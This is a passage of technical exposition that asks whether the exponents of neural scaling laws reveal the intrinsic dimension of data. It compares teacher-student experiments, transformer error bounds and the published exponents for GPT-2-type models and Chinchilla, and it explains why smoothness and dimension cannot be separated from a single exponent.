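Sharma and Kaplan tested the prediction with random "teacher" networks of 2 to 19 inputs, which supplied unlimited training data for "student" networks of various sizes. They found that $4/\alpha_W$ was very close to the dimension of the students' final-layer vectors. When the teacher was the sum of a three-input and a six-input network, $4/\alpha_W$ matched the dimension of the larger part, even though the measured dimension was about the sum of the two parts' dimensions. Here the target's structure determined the exponent. Small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 also fitted the formula quite well. For GPT-2-type models the published exponent is 0.076, so $4/\alpha_W$ is about 53, while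 the measured dimension is over 90. This satisfies the inequality but is far from equality.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to the sample size. The distance to the nearest training input shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, so if the outputs have no noise and the network fits them all, the same reasoning gives $\alpha_n \approx 4/d$. The paper calls this regime *resolution-limited*. In the *variance-limited* regime, either the sample is much larger than the network, or the network's width is much larger than the sample size. The loss then approaches its limit with exponent 1 for any data, so the exponent contains no information about dimension.

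They found that teacher and student networks followed $4/d$, but call the relationship on standard image sets "less clear". Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer groups had no visible effect on the exponent, while adding Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 images changed it strongly. This suggests that the inputs matter more than the labels. But noise also destroys information about the class, which raises the lowest achievable loss. A curve that levels off at a higher loss looks flatter on logarithmic axes even if its rate hasn't changed.

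Havrilla and Liao proved an error bound for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For inputs on a $d$-dimensional manifold and a target with $\beta \le 1$, the squared error is at most of order $Dd^2n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, up to logarithms and a factor for the number of charts. They assumed $\beta = 1$ and compared the predicted exponent $2/(2+d)$ with the exponents measured for small language models trained on web text, database code and simple stories. The measured exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the predictions.

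Such close agreement is less impressive than it looks, because an exponent of 0.12 with an error of 0.02 either way is consistent with any dimension from 12 to 18. The agreement also depends on the dimension estimator and on $\beta$. Sharma and Kaplan's dimension of 90 would give a predicted exponent of 0.02, and $\beta = 2$ with $d = 15$ would give 0.21. For model size, Havrilla and Liao's estimate of 15.6 for web text gives a predicted exponent of $2/d = 0.13$, but the published exponent for GPT-2-type models is 0.076.

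Working backwards from measured exponents doesn't settle the dimension of text either. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, has a published model-size exponent $\alpha_W$ of 0.34. The formula $4/\alpha_W$ gives 53 dimensions for GPT-2-type models and 12 for Chinchilla, while $2/\alpha_W$ gives 26 and 6. Part of the difference between the models comes from the fits, since the Chinchilla fit subtracts an estimated lowest achievable loss. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses $2/\alpha_W$ and attributes the difference to insufficient training data for the earlier large models. It presents the resulting dimensions only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

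Other measurements contradict the formula more directly. Kam and colleagues cite a regression problem with one input coordinate in which the exponent was 1 instead of the predicted 4. In their own experiments on modular addition, the test loss fell exponentially towards a floor as the network got wider. This curve explained at least 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the loss for every prime they tried, while a power law explained at most 91%. The inputs in modular addition form a finite set with exact symmetries, so a theory that divides a continuous set into ever finer pieces hardly applies to them.

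### The unknown smoothness

A measured learning curve can't determine the dimension unless we know how smooth the target is. If the error falls like $n^{-r}$ with $r = 2\beta/(2\beta+d)$, then

$$\frac\beta d = \frac{r}{2(1-r)},$$

so the exponent fixes only the ratio of smoothness to dimension. The exponent of 0.20 for MNIST without added noise fits $d = 13$ with $\beta = 1.6$, and it fits $d = 37$ with $\beta = 4.6$. It even fits the full 784 dimensions with $\beta = 98$. Nobody knows the smoothness of the function that assigns digits to images. If there is a gap between the classes, a function with derivatives of every order can assign all the labels correctly.

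The theorems also give only upper bounds on the error for the worst target in a class, so a learning curve that falls faster doesn't contradict them. A slower curve might mean that training failed to find a good network or that the sample was still too small for the rate to apply.

Comparing two exponents avoids some of this freedom. If both the approximation rate and the learning rate are exact, then $\alpha_W = 2\beta/d$ and $\alpha_n = 2\beta/(2\beta+d)$, and Havrilla and Liao point out that the dimension cancels:

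$$\alpha_n = \frac{\alpha_W}{1 + \alpha_W}.$$

The smoothness also cancels. The formula predicts a sample-size exponent of 0.25 for Chinchilla, where the published value is 0.28, and 0.07 for GPT-2-type models, where the published value is 0.095. It always makes the sample-size exponent $\alpha_n$ smaller than the model-size exponent $\alpha_W$, but Sharma and Kaplan note that the published $\alpha_n$ is almost always slightly larger. If both rates are exact, no choice of $\beta$ and $d$ can explain this. Bahri and colleagues' noise-free argument gives equal exponents, which is closer to the observations.

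We can also change the inputs and keep the smoothness fixed, in which case the formula for $r$ makes $1/r - 1$ proportional to $d$. In the MNIST experiment, adding noise in 100 directions reduced the size of the exponent from 0.20 to 0.16. This corresponds to a dimension increase of about 30%, or 40% if the fitted error was not squared, so an initial dimension of 13 would rise to between 17 and 19. Nakada and Imaizumi report no dimension estimates for the noisy images, so we can't confirm this from their data.
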